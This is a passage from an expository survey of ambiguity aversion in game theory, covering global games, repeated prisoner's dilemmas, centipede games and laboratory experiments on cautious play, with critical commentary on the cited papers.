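News known to be of poor quality can have the opposite effect from news of unknown quality. Ui shows this with a model in which investing pays θ + l − 1, where θ is the state and l is the share of others who invest, and staying out still pays 0. If everyone knew that θ was between 0 and 1, there would again be two equilibria, one in which everyone invests and one in which no one does.

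Private signals can remove one of the equilibria. A person with a very low signal stays out whatever the others do. Someone with a slightly higher signal expects some others to have very low ones, so they stay out too, and the same reasoning extends to higher signals. Similarly, people with very high signals always invest, which encourages those with slightly lower signals to invest. If the signals are precise enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and people invest only if their signal is above it.

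Suppose θ is normally distributed with mean 0.55 and variance 1/2. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error.

| What people know about the precision | Cutoff | Share who invest, on average |
|---|---|---|
| It is 2 | 0.36 | 57% |
| It is 1 | 0.08 | 65% |
| It is between 1 and 4 (and is in fact 2) | 0.44 | 54% |

When people know that their signals are poor, they rely more on the average state, which at 0.55 is high enough to make investing profitable if half of the others invest. When they do not know how good the signals are, they judge investing by whichever precision makes it look worst. Staying out always yields 0, whatever the precision. Ui calls such an action a safe action, and finds that ambiguity about the quality of information always moves the highest equilibrium cutoff towards it.

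If there would be only one equilibrium at each precision that people consider possible, there is also only one under ambiguity. Ambiguity can also leave a single equilibrium when there would be several at a known precision. For example, if the mean of θ is 0.4 and the precision is known to be 0.1, there are three equilibria: one in which over 99% of people invest, one in which almost nobody does, and one in between. If the precision could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, only an equilibrium with almost no investment remains. The high-investment equilibrium disappears because a person with bad enough news stays out in case the news is reliable, even if everyone else invests. An equilibrium with low investment remains because a person with good news fears that it is uninformative.

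In this model, a few people with extremely good signals would still invest, since a high enough θ makes investing worthwhile even if no one else invests. In the opening example nobody invests, because a lone investor cannot succeed in any state of the world.

### Who gains when players choose safety

Choosing the safe action can either cause or prevent a financial crisis. In one of Ui's applications, creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a company. A creditor who renews gets 1 if the company's project succeeds and 0 if it fails, while one who refuses gets collateral worth, say, 0.6. The project fails if the share of creditors who refuse reaches θ, so a higher θ means a stronger project.

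If creditors know the precision of their information, the project fails when θ is 0.6 or less, however precise the information is. If the precision is really 1 but creditors think it could be as low as 0.25, the project fails when θ is about 0.67 or less, so some projects that creditors would otherwise have kept alive collapse. When collateral is worth less than 0.5, the creditors' worst case is instead that their information is very precise. A regulator who wants to reassure creditors would therefore have to know whether they fear low or high precision.

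Currency speculators are in the opposite position. They profit from an attack only if enough of them join, and not attacking is the safe action. Ambiguity about the quality of their information makes them attack less, which hurts them as a group and helps the country's central bank.

Ui applies this to Thailand in 1997. The central bank hid how much of its foreign reserves it had spent defending the baht, which floated on 2 July after several waves of attacks. Ui argues that if speculators had known the true figure, more of them would have attacked and the baht would have floated much earlier. The argument is plausible, but hiding the losses could also have delayed the crisis simply by making the reserves look larger than they were.

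The source of ambiguity matters for policy. A better audit of the project, or a reliable figure for the reserves, would remove doubt about the state of the world and therefore about how others will react. Such information would do little for the two sides in the peace process, who already know what they would gain and lose from peace but need to learn about each other.

Ui's players are also extreme pessimists who consider only the worst possible precision. Ui expects the same effects to be weaker under decision rules that give some weight to every possible precision. A range as narrow as 0.65 to 0.70 would then be much less likely to stop all investment.

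### Restoring cooperation

A lower δ, meaning that each side is more confident in its expectations about the other, makes the peaceful equilibrium possible again. It does not guarantee peace, because two sides that confidently expect each other to do nothing will still do nothing.

A credible minimum contribution can help sustain cooperation. Koessler and Pahlke find that vaguer information about others lowers the highest equilibrium contribution in public-good games with strategic complements, the reverse of their result for substitutes. For example, their model allows a joint project in which four partners each contribute between 0 and 1, and each receives the square of the average contribution minus 0.3 for each unit they contribute. Each gets 0.7 if all contribute fully, but a pessimist contributes only if the other three are sure to give at least 1.9 in total. A report that everyone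 gives at least half guarantees only 1.5 from the other three, so full contribution is not an equilibrium. A report that everyone gives at least two thirds guarantees 2, which is enough to sustain full contribution. Whatever the report, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

Minimum guarantees work less well in the peace-making game because of the jump at full effort. If inspectors could assure each side that the other would make at least half the full effort, the highest tolerable δ would rise from 0.625 to 0.71. Even a guarantee of almost full effort would raise it only to 0.83, since a side that makes full effort still does not get peace if the other makes slightly less.

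Another remedy is to reduce the loss from cooperating alone. If outside governments promise 0.2 to a side that makes full effort when the other does not, that side's loss falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and peace remains an equilibrium for δ up to 0.83. If they promise more than 0.3, full effort is best whatever the other side does, so peace is the only equilibrium and the governments never have to pay.

The money has to go to the side that makes the effort. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 also reduces the lone peacemaker's loss, from 0.3 to 0.2, but it doubles what the other side gets for doing nothing, so the highest tolerable δ rises only to 0.67.

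Compensation can fail when investors are very unsure about p. In Ui's opening example, refunding part of their losses has no effect if p could be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, because people with bad news still fear a sure loss, however small. But if p is between 0.65 and 0.70, refunding a fifth of the loss is enough to restore the equilibrium in which everyone invests.

In the peace-making game, one optimistic side may be enough to get both sides to make an effort, without outside money. If its δα is above 0.375, it makes full effort whatever it expects the other side to do. The other side joins in if it knows this and its own δ(1 − α) is at most 0.625. If the other side's doubts are stronger than that, the optimistic side makes the effort alone and gets a payoff of −0.3, which is worse than if neither side had tried.

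## The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

In the peace-making game, a side that is sure of the other's full effort wants to make a full effort too. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by contrast, players who care only about their own payoffs do better by defecting, no matter how sure they are that the other will cooperate. Ambiguity starts to matter when the players meet more than once or care about more than their own payoffs.

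### A single round

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, as the test for two-action games showed, a pure pessimist always defects. So does an optimist, because under neo-additive beliefs defecting is worth more than cooperating by

(1 − δ)(1 + p) + δ(1 + α),

where p is the player's estimate of the probability that the other will cooperate. This is always between 1 and 2.

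Defecting is also better under the maxmin rule. Under the distribution in the player's set that is worst for defecting, cooperating has an expected payoff at least 1 lower, and the worst case for cooperating may be lower still. Defecting also keeps its advantage under the Choquet integral, whatever the capacity, because adding 1 to every payoff adds 1 to the integral.

All of this assumes that a player's choice does not change her belief about what the other will choose. It does not cover a player like De Marco and Romaniello's hunter, who suspects that the partner might see the choice and respond to it.

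### Doubting the other player's altruism

Many people cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, perhaps because they care about each other's payoffs. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, assumes that each player values an outcome at her own payoff plus a fraction of the other's. Defection may then no longer be dominant, and a player's best choice can depend on what she expects the other to do.

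Suppose that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator −1. A player with a = 0.5 values cooperating with a cooperator at 4.5 and defecting against one at 3.5. Against a defector, she values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 1.5. Her altruism turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, and she cooperates if she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability at least 1/3.

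In Hashidate's model, players know their own altruism but not the other player's, and their beliefs about the other's altruism can differ or be wrong. Even when both share the same correct belief, two equilibria can exist. With the payoffs above, if everyone's a lies between 1/4 and 2/3, everyone cooperates when they expect cooperation and defects when they expect defection.

Hashidate then lets players distrust their beliefs, using a rule called multiplier preferences. The player starts from one probability distribution and considers others as well, but the rule penalises each alternative more the further it is from the original. Less confidence means a smaller penalty, so bad scenarios get more weight. Hashidate finds a threshold of confidence below which cooperation breaks down, even if the original belief is correct and supports cooperation. For example, the player above might think the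 other has a 1/2 chance of cooperating. She would cooperate if she trusted this estimate, but would defect if distrust made her act as though the probability were below 1/3.

This depends on the loss from being exploited (2 in this example) being larger than the gain from exploiting a cooperator (1). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain is larger. A player with a = 0.5 then prefers defecting against a cooperator by 0.5 and cooperating with a defector by 1, which makes her game chicken. A pure pessimist who expects the other player to cooperate will cooperate if δ is at least 1/3, so distrust can also support cooperation between altruists.

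Hashidate's September 2026 draft also states that, when players know each other's altruism and the fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to defect, low altruism sustains cooperation and high altruism prevents it. That cannot be right for players with no altruism, since each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

### Two rounds and a wary copycat

Now suppose that two selfish players play the game twice and both know that the second round is the last. Backward induction starts with that round, where defecting is best whatever happened before, so a rational opponent will defect. Nothing a player does in round one can change that, so she defects in round one as well.

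Dow and Werlang showed by example that this argument can fail under their definition of equilibrium, because a player can expect a rational reply in round two without ruling out every other reply. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can illustrate this.

Suppose a player's best estimate is that her opponent will cooperate in round one and defect in round two. The only other possibility she considers is that her opponent is a wary copycat, who defects in round one and then copies her round-one move in round two. The table shows her total payoff over both rounds against each of these opponents, with a third kind included for comparison.

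| | Other cooperates, then defects | Wary copycat | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defect twice | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If she cooperates first, she gets at least 4 from either opponent she considers possible. If she defects twice, she gets 6 from the opponent she expects but only 2 from the copycat. A pure pessimist with degree of ambiguity δ values defecting twice at 6 − 4δ, so she cooperates in round one if δ is at least 1/2.

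If both players hold these beliefs, cooperating and then defecting is a best response for each. It is also the only strategy in the support of either belief, so the beliefs are an equilibrium in Dow and Werlang's sense. Each player gets 4, compared with 2 under backward induction and 6 if both cooperated throughout.

No rational player would act like the copycat, who may cooperate in the last round. But Dow and Werlang's definition requires only strategies in the support to be best responses, so the copycat's strategy can lie outside the support and still affect the player's choice. They describe the players in their equilibrium as lacking logical omniscience, meaning that the players need not know everything that follows from what they know.

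The result shows that cooperation is possible, but more ambiguity does not necessarily bring more of it. Suppose the player also fears an opponent who always defects. Her worst-case payoff is now 1 from cooperating first and still 2 from defecting twice. With the same δ for the wider set of fears, cooperating first is worth 4 − 3δ and defecting twice is worth 6 − 4δ. Defection is better by 2 − δ, so no degree of ambiguity makes her cooperate.

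Neo-additive beliefs over all the opponent's strategies have the same effect, because any of those strategies can then be the worst case. Optimism doesn't favor cooperation either, since the best possible payoff is 8 for cooperating first and 10 for defecting twice. Cooperation in round one therefore depends on a rather specific fear, that the opponent will defect in round one but would repay cooperation in round two.

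### Hope of meeting a reciprocator

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, give the best-known explanation of cooperation in finitely repeated games. They assume a small probability that the other player is not an ordinary payoff maximiser, and because this probability is known, the explanation does not involve ambiguity. The other player might, for example, play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A rational player may then cooperate to keep a cooperative partner, and may imitate tit for tat so that others will cooperate with her.

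In the two-round game, suppose the other player plays tit for tat with probability μ and otherwise cooperates first and then defects. Cooperating first gives the player 8μ + 4(1 − μ), and defecting twice gives her 6, so she cooperates if μ is at least 1/2. The pessimist's threshold for δ was also 1/2, because in both cases the player gives up 2 for some chance of being 4 better off. However, the pessimist cooperates to protect herself against a partner who will punish her, whereas Kreps and colleagues' player hopes to be repaid.

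The threshold probability of 1/2 is not small, but it falls quickly in longer games because a player who defects early reveals that she does not play tit for tat and puts many rounds of cooperation at risk. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length.

Rothe (2011), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games*, objects that this approach requires an outside observer to know the probabilities of the various irrational types before seeing any data, and that the supposedly irrational types are really rational players with unusual preferences. Rothe argues that a theory that singles out some strategies as rational makes every other strategy irrational. A player who meets an irrational opponent should therefore not rule out any of these other strategies, and representing such beliefs requires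 a set of priors or a capacity.

One of his examples shows the appeal of this. A man turns down a payoff of 4 to enter a game in which he can get at most 3. The woman playing against him then chooses between a safe payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays her 1 if he makes his best move and loses her 99 if he does not. Under standard theory, she should gamble, because his best move is better for him whatever she does. But she has just seen him make an irrational choice, and many people in her position would play safe.

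Rothe states in his abstract that his approach can resolve the paradox of backward induction in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the two-round game, however, the kind of doubt he describes leads to defection. A player who excludes no irrational strategy has to consider an opponent who always defects, and so loses the reason to cooperate in the first round. Rothe's principle justifies defection more convincingly, but it also rules out the copycat example's assumption that a player fears only some irrational strategies.

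### Beliefs that change during play

Players learn something in each round, and ambiguity-averse players may then abandon their plans. The bettor at Ellsberg's urn, who is sure of at least 18 black and at least 18 yellow balls, prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Suppose she makes that bet and then learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the lowest probability of red is 30/72 (about 0.42) and the lowest probability of black is 18/48 (about 0.38). She now wishes she had bet on "red or yellow", although the two bets would have paid the same if the ball had been yellow.

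Another method, the Dempster–Shafer rule, keeps only the distributions under which the news was most likely. These have 42 black balls, so black now has a probability of 0.58 and the bettor is happy with her choice. Rothe, who uses this rule, says that no method of updating non-additive beliefs always avoids such reversals, and that only experiments can settle which method describes people best.

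The reversals do not affect the two-round dilemma, because defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes by then. They can matter with three or more rounds, because a player who plans in round one to cooperate again in round two may no longer want to when round two arrives, and an opponent who foresees this will not rely on her.

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and the Centipede Game*, deal with the problem by assuming consistent planning. Each player predicts her own future preferences and considers only plans that she will actually carry out. Players also become less sure of their estimates after a surprise. If something happens that a player gave probability π, her degree of ambiguity rises from δ to

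δ / (δ + (1 − δ)π).

For example, a δ of 0.2 rises to 1/3 after an event she thought had a probability of 1/2, and to 1 after an event she thought had a probability of 0. Her degree of optimism stays the same.

In the centipede game, two players take turns, and each can either stop the game or give up a little to benefit the other. Eichberger and colleagues compare it to two countries that disarm in stages. Both players gain a lot if the game goes on for long, but backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. They find that ambiguity aversion leads to the same outcome, because stopping gives a certain payoff and continuing does not. Cooperation for many rounds requires moderate optimism.

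The apparent conflict with Dow and Werlang's result comes from a difference in what players fear in the two models. Neo-additive pessimists fear the worst possible reply to each of their plans. In the centipede game, that reply is for the other player to stop immediately. The copycat example works only because the player does not fear every possible reply.

The cooperative equilibrium also depends on how the support is defined. Lo's definition rules it out because the copycat's strategy would have to be a best response, and it isn't one. Eichberger and colleagues call a strategy outside the support ambiguous if it gets weight when the player evaluates some plans but not others. The copycat's strategy is ambiguous in this sense because it gets weight δ when the player considers defecting twice and no weight when she considers cooperating first. A fair objection is that nothing in the game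 explains why she worries about a copycat and not about someone who always defects.

### Urns as a threat

Players can also create ambiguity on purpose. In *Repetition and cooperation*, Demeze-Jouatsa (2018) studies finitely repeated games in which ambiguity-averse players can choose their actions with an Ellsberg urn. He finds that even very slight ambiguity can make cooperation possible in some games with only one Nash equilibrium.

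His opening example has three players. In its Nash equilibrium, the first two play heads or tails against each other and get 0 on average. If the third player helps them, they get 6 each and the helper gets 0. A third player who refuses gets 1 if the second player shows heads and 2 if tails, or 1.5 on average. When the players know which round is last and randomise in the ordinary way, the third player never helps, because the others cannot credibly punish a refusal.

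If the second player can replace the coin with an urn in which the probability of heads may be as high as 0.6, the third player, who considers the worst case, values refusing at 1.4 instead of 1.5. The other two lose nothing when the urn is used, so the threat to use it is credible. Helping in a round in which the second player shows heads lowers the third player's payoff by 1, so ten later rounds with a threatened loss of 0.1 each are enough to make helping worthwhile. If the probability of heads could be at most 0.51, it would take a hundred rounds. Once the first two players can expect help, they have something to lose, so the threat of ending cooperation can influence them too.

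Demeze-Jouatsa proves that such cooperation requires every player to have more than one possible equilibrium payoff in the remaining rounds. If the stage game provides only one, an urn has to create another. An urn cannot do this in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to any urn the other player uses. The only equilibrium payoff in each remaining round is therefore 1, and no player can credibly threaten anything worse.

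### No last round

If the game has no known last round, selfish players can cooperate without ambiguity. Under the strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Cooperating brings 3 in every round, while defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

3/(1 − β) ≥ 5 + β/(1 − β),

which holds when the discount factor β is at least 0.5. This lowest sufficient value is the critical discount factor. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that economists commonly treat a higher critical value as a sign that cooperation is less likely, and that β can also stand for the probability that the game continues after each round.

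In *Ambiguity and long-run cooperation in strategic games*, Rojas and Vergara (2021) find that ambiguity makes long-run cooperation less likely because it weakens the punishment. For a pure pessimist with δ = 0.2, a round of cooperation is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and defecting against a player she expects to cooperate is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A round of punishment is still worth 1. If these values repeat from round to round, cooperation requires β to be at least (4.2 − 2.4)/(4.2 − 1), or 0.56. This critical value rises to 0.67 at δ = 0.4 and reaches 1 at δ = 2/3, where a round of cooperation and a round of punishment are worth the same to her.

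The condition that Rojas and Vergara derive in their appendix is stricter, because their players also doubt that cooperation will last. In each round, a pure pessimist gives only a weight of 1 − δ to the other player continuing to cooperate. If the other defects, her δ jumps to 1 and she defects forever. The future benefits of cooperation therefore shrink by a factor of 1 − δ in every round, in addition to ordinary discounting, and the critical discount factor becomes

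(2 − δ) / (4(1 − δ)²).

| | Pure pessimist, values simply repeat | Pure pessimist, Rojas and Vergara's condition | α = 0.5, Rojas and Vergara's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| δ = 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| δ = 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| δ = 0.4 | 0.67 | none | 0.94 |
| δ at which it reaches 1 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

When δ is between 0.36 and 2/3, a pessimist prefers a round of cooperation to one of punishment, but no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. *Ambiguity and Long-Run Cooperation in Strategic Games* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this can happen. When δ is above 2/3, she prefers mutual defection from the start.

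For α = 0.5, Rojas and Vergara prove that the critical discount factor always rises with δ. (One formula in their proof multiplies by a term where it should divide, but the conclusion still holds after the correction.) The 2015 version, *Ambiguity and long-run cooperation*, states that ambiguity makes cooperation in the repeated dilemma less likely whatever the players' optimism. Optimism does not help cooperation because it makes punishment seem milder. An optimist hopes the other player will relent and cooperate, which would give her 5 instead of 1. If values simply repeat, a complete optimist with δ = 0.2 needs a β of 0.63, more than the pessimist's 0.56.

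In the model, one defection raises δ to 1, but fifty rounds of cooperation leave it unchanged. If the first cooperative round removed all doubt instead, a pure pessimist who began with δ = 0.2 would need a β of 0.53 rather than 0.70. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how much people learn from seeing others cooperate.

Ambiguity can also help and hinder the same cartel. In the Cournot duopoly with a unit cost of 0.1, pessimism brings output closer to the collusive level even if the firms meet only once. When they meet repeatedly, Rojas and Vergara's condition gives these critical discount factors for firms that try to sustain the collusive output:

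| δ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical discount factor | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0 |

At first, the fear that the agreement will break down makes collusion harder to sustain. As δ rises further, a cautious firm gains less and less by producing more than its share, until at δ = 0.69 it gains nothing. *Ambiguity is Detrimental for Long-Run Cooperation* (2016), another early version of the paper, concluded that ambiguity makes such markets more competitive. The 2018 version replaced this conclusion with the finding that the critical discount factor can move in complicated ways, which fits the duopoly better.

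## What laboratory experiments have found

In the models, the theorist chooses the values of δ and α. Experimenters cannot set a subject's doubts directly, so they change something that should affect those doubts, such as who the opponent is, or they change the payoff from a cautious choice. Subjects in these experiments often choose cautiously, roughly as the theory predicts. It is harder to tell whether ambiguity is the reason, because the cautious choice usually avoids ordinary risk too.

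### A grandmother and a game theorist

Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper ran what they believed to be the first experiment on ambiguity about opponents (*Granny versus Game Theorist*, 2006; journal version 2008). Fifty-four people in Bonn, nearly all students, played twelve games with three actions each. One group of 18 played every game against each of two opponents, an 84-year-old grandmother from a village in Saxony and a professor of game theory. Both were real people who had made their choices in advance, and according to the instructions, the grandmother had found the experiment hard to understand. Another 18 faced only the grandmother, and the last 18 played each other.

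These are a subject's own payoffs in one of the games with strategic complements:

| | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 3 | 27 | 27 |

B is the Nash action and A is the cautious one. On a scale from 0 to 5, subjects who faced both opponents rated their certainty about the professor's behaviour at 3.3 and about the grandmother's at 1.6. They were also more cautious against her:

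| | Cautious action against the grandmother | Cautious action against the professor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 36% | 21% | 0.11 |
| Substitutes | 28% | 18% | 0.10 |
| Complements with two equilibria | 55% | 33% | 0.08 |

(The paper also gives 47% as the share choosing another action against the grandmother in the last row, so one of the two figures must be slightly wrong.) None of the differences is significant at the 5% level, which is not surprising with 18 subjects.

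In the first row, the subjects who were less cautious against the professor did not switch to the Nash action. They chose B slightly less often against him than against her, and 44% of their choices against him were C, which neither theory predicts. Eichberger and colleagues suspect that the order of the games confused subjects. Subjects may also have chosen C out of generosity, because C and Z together give the highest joint payoff in all four games of this type. In one of them, a subject who expects Z gives up one point by choosing C instead of B and raises the professor's payoff from 0 to 100.

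The results from the other two groups also fit the theory poorly. Subjects who faced only the grandmother were no more cautious than those who played other students. They were more cautious than the first group was against the grandmother, yet they rated themselves more certain about her (2.6 versus 1.6). Eichberger and colleagues think that people judged her differently when they could compare her with the professor. If so, the experiment varied ambiguity less cleanly than intended.

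Changing the payoffs gave clearer results. Each type of game had four versions, in which the safe payoff rose from about 25 to about 97 while the highest payoff stayed at 100. In all three types of game, subjects facing the grandmother chose the cautious action significantly more often when it paid more. Against the professor, the change was not significant at the 5% level in any of them. A pessimist should respond this way to higher safe payoffs, but so should an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. If the cautious action pays 97 and the alternative pays either 100 or nothing, anyone who sees a more than 3% chance of getting nothing should choose the cautious action.

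### Complements and substitutes compared

Kelsey and le Roux (2016), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making*, set out to test whether ambiguity has opposite effects under complements and substitutes. Their 181 subjects, at the University of Exeter and St. Stephen's College in Delhi, each played two games of each kind. This is one of the games with complements, with the row player's payoff first:

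| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 115, 95 | 115, 100 | 115, 0 |
| Centre | 0, 95 | 135, 100 | 135, 0 |
| Bottom | 5, 105 | 105, 100 | 105, 135 |

The only pure Nash equilibrium is Centre and Middle. A pure pessimist in the row role who expects Middle values Centre at (1 − δ) × 135, so she chooses Top if δ is above 0.15. (The paper's appendix gives 0.85, which is the threshold for 1 − δ.)

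One of the games with substitutes was this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 70, 0 | 170, 150 |
| Centre | 100, 70 | 165, 165 | 165, 150 |
| Bottom | 150, 170 | 150, 165 | 150, 150 |

Bottom and Right are the cautious actions. (The appendix labels this as the second substitutes game, but it has the three pure Nash equilibria that the text ascribes to the first.) Among the 60 subjects who played only against people from their own university, these shares chose the cautious action:

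| | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, first game | 63% | same as Nash action |
| Complements, second game | 73% | same as Nash action |
| Substitutes, first game | 50% | 80% |
| Substitutes, second game | 67% | 77% |

Only 13% of row players chose the Nash action in one game with complements, and 17% did in the other. In the first substitutes game, 40% chose Centre. Kelsey and le Roux suggest that Centre's equal payoffs of 165 attracted people who cared about fairness.

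The two roles in that game differ in a single payoff. A row player who chooses Centre gets at least 100, while a column player who chooses Middle could get 0. Row players should therefore need more doubt before they choose the safe 150, and fewer of them chose it. However, players who assign an ordinary probability to the bad case would show the same difference.

The column players' choices also show how much the row players gave up by playing safe. In the complements game above, 87% of column players chose Middle, so Centre would have earned at least 117 on average, compared with a certain 115 from Top. A risk-averse person who guessed the odds correctly could easily prefer Top. In the first substitutes game, Centre would have earned about 161, compared with a certain 150 from Bottom. The half of row players who chose Bottom were either very averse to risk, mistaken about the odds or averse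 to ambiguity. Kelsey and le Roux did not ask subjects for their beliefs, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

Kelsey and le Roux also tried to compare more ambiguity with less by having some Exeter students play against opponents in Delhi, whom they expected the students to find harder to predict. Row players were more cautious against these opponents in the games with complements (83% and 87%) but not in the games with substitutes. When subjects chose separately against a local and a foreign opponent, row players were less cautious against the foreign one in three of the four games. Overall, the differences were not significant.

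Two features of the design may have hidden an effect. A student's choice could not change the foreign opponent's earnings, and the experimenters overheard subjects worrying that treating the foreigner differently would look racist. A foreign opponent also may not be more ambiguous. Kelsey and le Roux cite an experiment by Kelsey and Peryman in which British subjects seemed to have a fairly definite expectation that Asian opponents would be cautious. Without a working contrast between more and less ambiguity, the main evidence is that people departed from Nash equilibrium in the predicted direction.

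These games also don't test whether ambiguity can increase cooperation. In both of Kelsey and le Roux's games with substitutes, the two players do worse when both are cautious than at the Nash equilibrium. Their combined payoff falls from 330 to 300 in the game above if they move from Centre and Middle to Bottom and Right, and from 200 to 50 in one of the substitutes games with the grandmother. Players in such games start at or near the best joint outcome, so if caution has any effect, it moves them past that outcome.

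### A safe option in a coordination game

Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, gave one player a way to avoid depending on the other. The 80 subjects, again in Exeter and Delhi, played this game six times with different values of x and no feedback:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, x |
| Bottom | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, x |

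When x is between 100 and 300, Right is always better than Middle for the column player, so the row player should not expect Middle and should choose Bottom. The column player should foresee this and choose Left, which then pays 300. Right is therefore not part of any Nash equilibrium, but 73% of column players chose it when x was 120, and 98% did when x was 260.

The column players' choices of Right are strong evidence against Nash equilibrium but much weaker evidence for ambiguity aversion. The row players split about evenly between Top and Bottom, so Left earned the column players roughly 150 on average. Right paid x, and four of the six values of x (170, 200, 230 and 260) were higher than that. In those rounds, Right was the best choice even for someone who did not mind risk and knew exactly how row players behaved.

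The other two rounds are more informative. At x = 120, most people preferred a certain 120 to roughly even odds of 300 or nothing, which ordinary risk aversion can explain. At x = 60, 30% still chose Right for a certain 60, although picking Left a quarter of the time and Middle otherwise would have averaged 75 whatever the row player did. That round came last, and Kelsey and le Roux suggest that some subjects had got used to choosing Right.

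Kelsey and le Roux also consider the cognitive hierarchy model, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A column player who thinks that row players choose at random would take a guaranteed 200 over Left. Kelsey and le Roux object that this model can fit almost anything, because its user can freely choose how many steps people reason. They also had to adjust their own account, raising δ to 0.6 because the 0.5 suggested by an earlier study did not predict Right at x = 120.

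They propose a better test but did not run it. A computer would replace the row player and choose Top and Bottom as often as the human row players had, and the column player would know these odds. If column players then chose Right less often, ambiguity would be a more likely explanation than risk aversion for their original choices.

### Contributions to a common fund

A public goods experiment by Di Mauro and Castro (2011) comes closer to testing the claim about cooperation. As Kelsey and le Roux describe it, subjects knew that a computer simulated the other player, so they had no reason to contribute out of kindness or in the hope of a kind response. They contributed significantly more when the computer's behaviour was ambiguous than when it was risky. This supports Eichberger and Kelsey's explanation of generous giving and makes the result harder to explain by altruism or ordinary risk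 aversion. The main limitation is that a simulated partner has no motives or reasoning for subjects to guess at.

In other experiments, the ambiguity is about the task instead of the other players. For *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,500 people who matched the Spanish population in age, gender, education and region. Each person belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a safe. A thief might take everything, but the group could make this less likely by paying enough into a common pot.

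In the version with known odds, the pot had to reach either €5 or €10, with equal probability. Subjects kept the money with probability 0.9 if the pot was sufficient and 0.1 if it was not. In a second version, they knew the required amount was €5 or €10 but not how likely each was. In a third, they knew only that the chance of keeping the money was at least 0.8 with a sufficient pot and at most 0.2 without one. A fourth version combined both kinds of ambiguity.

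Players who follow the maxmin rule should contribute most in the fourth version, because they plan for the worst case, in which the group needs the full €10 and the money is certain to be lost if the pot falls short. Excluding equilibria in weakly dominated strategies, their only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to pay €2. With known odds, risk-neutral players also have equilibria in which the pot contains €5 or nothing.

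The average contribution was €2.75 with known odds and between €2.64 and €2.77 in the other versions. The standard error was about €0.10, so having both kinds of ambiguity is unlikely to increase contributions by more than about €0.22. Brañas-Garza and colleagues conclude that policymakers need not worry much about ambiguity in problems such as climate change.

The experiment is too limited to support that conclusion. Average contributions would have put more than €13 in a group's pot, so there was little reason to give more. The instructions also never mentioned that any probabilities were missing, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues suspect that many people treat a range and an exact number as much the same. Most importantly for game theory, subjects in every version were unsure what the other four would pay, so the experiment measured the effect of adding ambiguity about the task without changing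 the ambiguity about other players.

Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked people what they expected the others to pay. With known odds, the average answer was about €9.20 for the other four together, and ambiguity did not significantly change it. People who expected more from the others also gave more themselves, about 17 cents for each extra euro they expected. Someone who saw the others' money as a substitute for her own would instead give less when she expected more from them. Participants may have been following what they thought others did, or assuming that others were like them.

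Subjects also rated how reliable they thought their estimates were, and this confidence seems to have mattered. Those who expected the other four to pay between €5 and €9, and whose own payment could therefore be decisive, gave less than other subjects, and the difference was larger if they trusted their estimate. Among these potentially decisive contributors, those who were less sure of the others therefore tended to give more, as a pessimist would if payments were substitutes. However, this is a correlation between people who may differ in many other ways, and payments in this game are not always substitutes, because the first euros are useless unless others help to reach the required amount.

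### Separating ambiguity from risk and generosity

To show ambiguity aversion in a game, researchers need to find people who choose cautiously even though their own best estimate of what the opponent will do, together with their attitude to risk, favours another action. This requires measuring their beliefs. In the experiment with the grandmother, subjects only listed the opponent's actions they had considered, without probabilities, and were not paid for careful answers.

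Kelsey and le Roux report that Colman and Pulford (2007) compared an ambiguous game with a risky version of the same game. Colman and Pulford found that players treated ambiguity differently from risk and preferred to avoid it whenever they could, which they attribute to a loss of confidence.

Calford asks whether people respond to uncertainty about an opponent as if they had a single probability distribution in mind, and whether they can tell when the opponent faces ambiguity too. According to Kelsey and le Roux, he found that risk and ambiguity both affect behaviour in games, but that what subjects said about their opponent's preferences was unrelated to how they played. This is a problem for equilibrium theories, in which players predict each other's choices partly from each other's attitudes.

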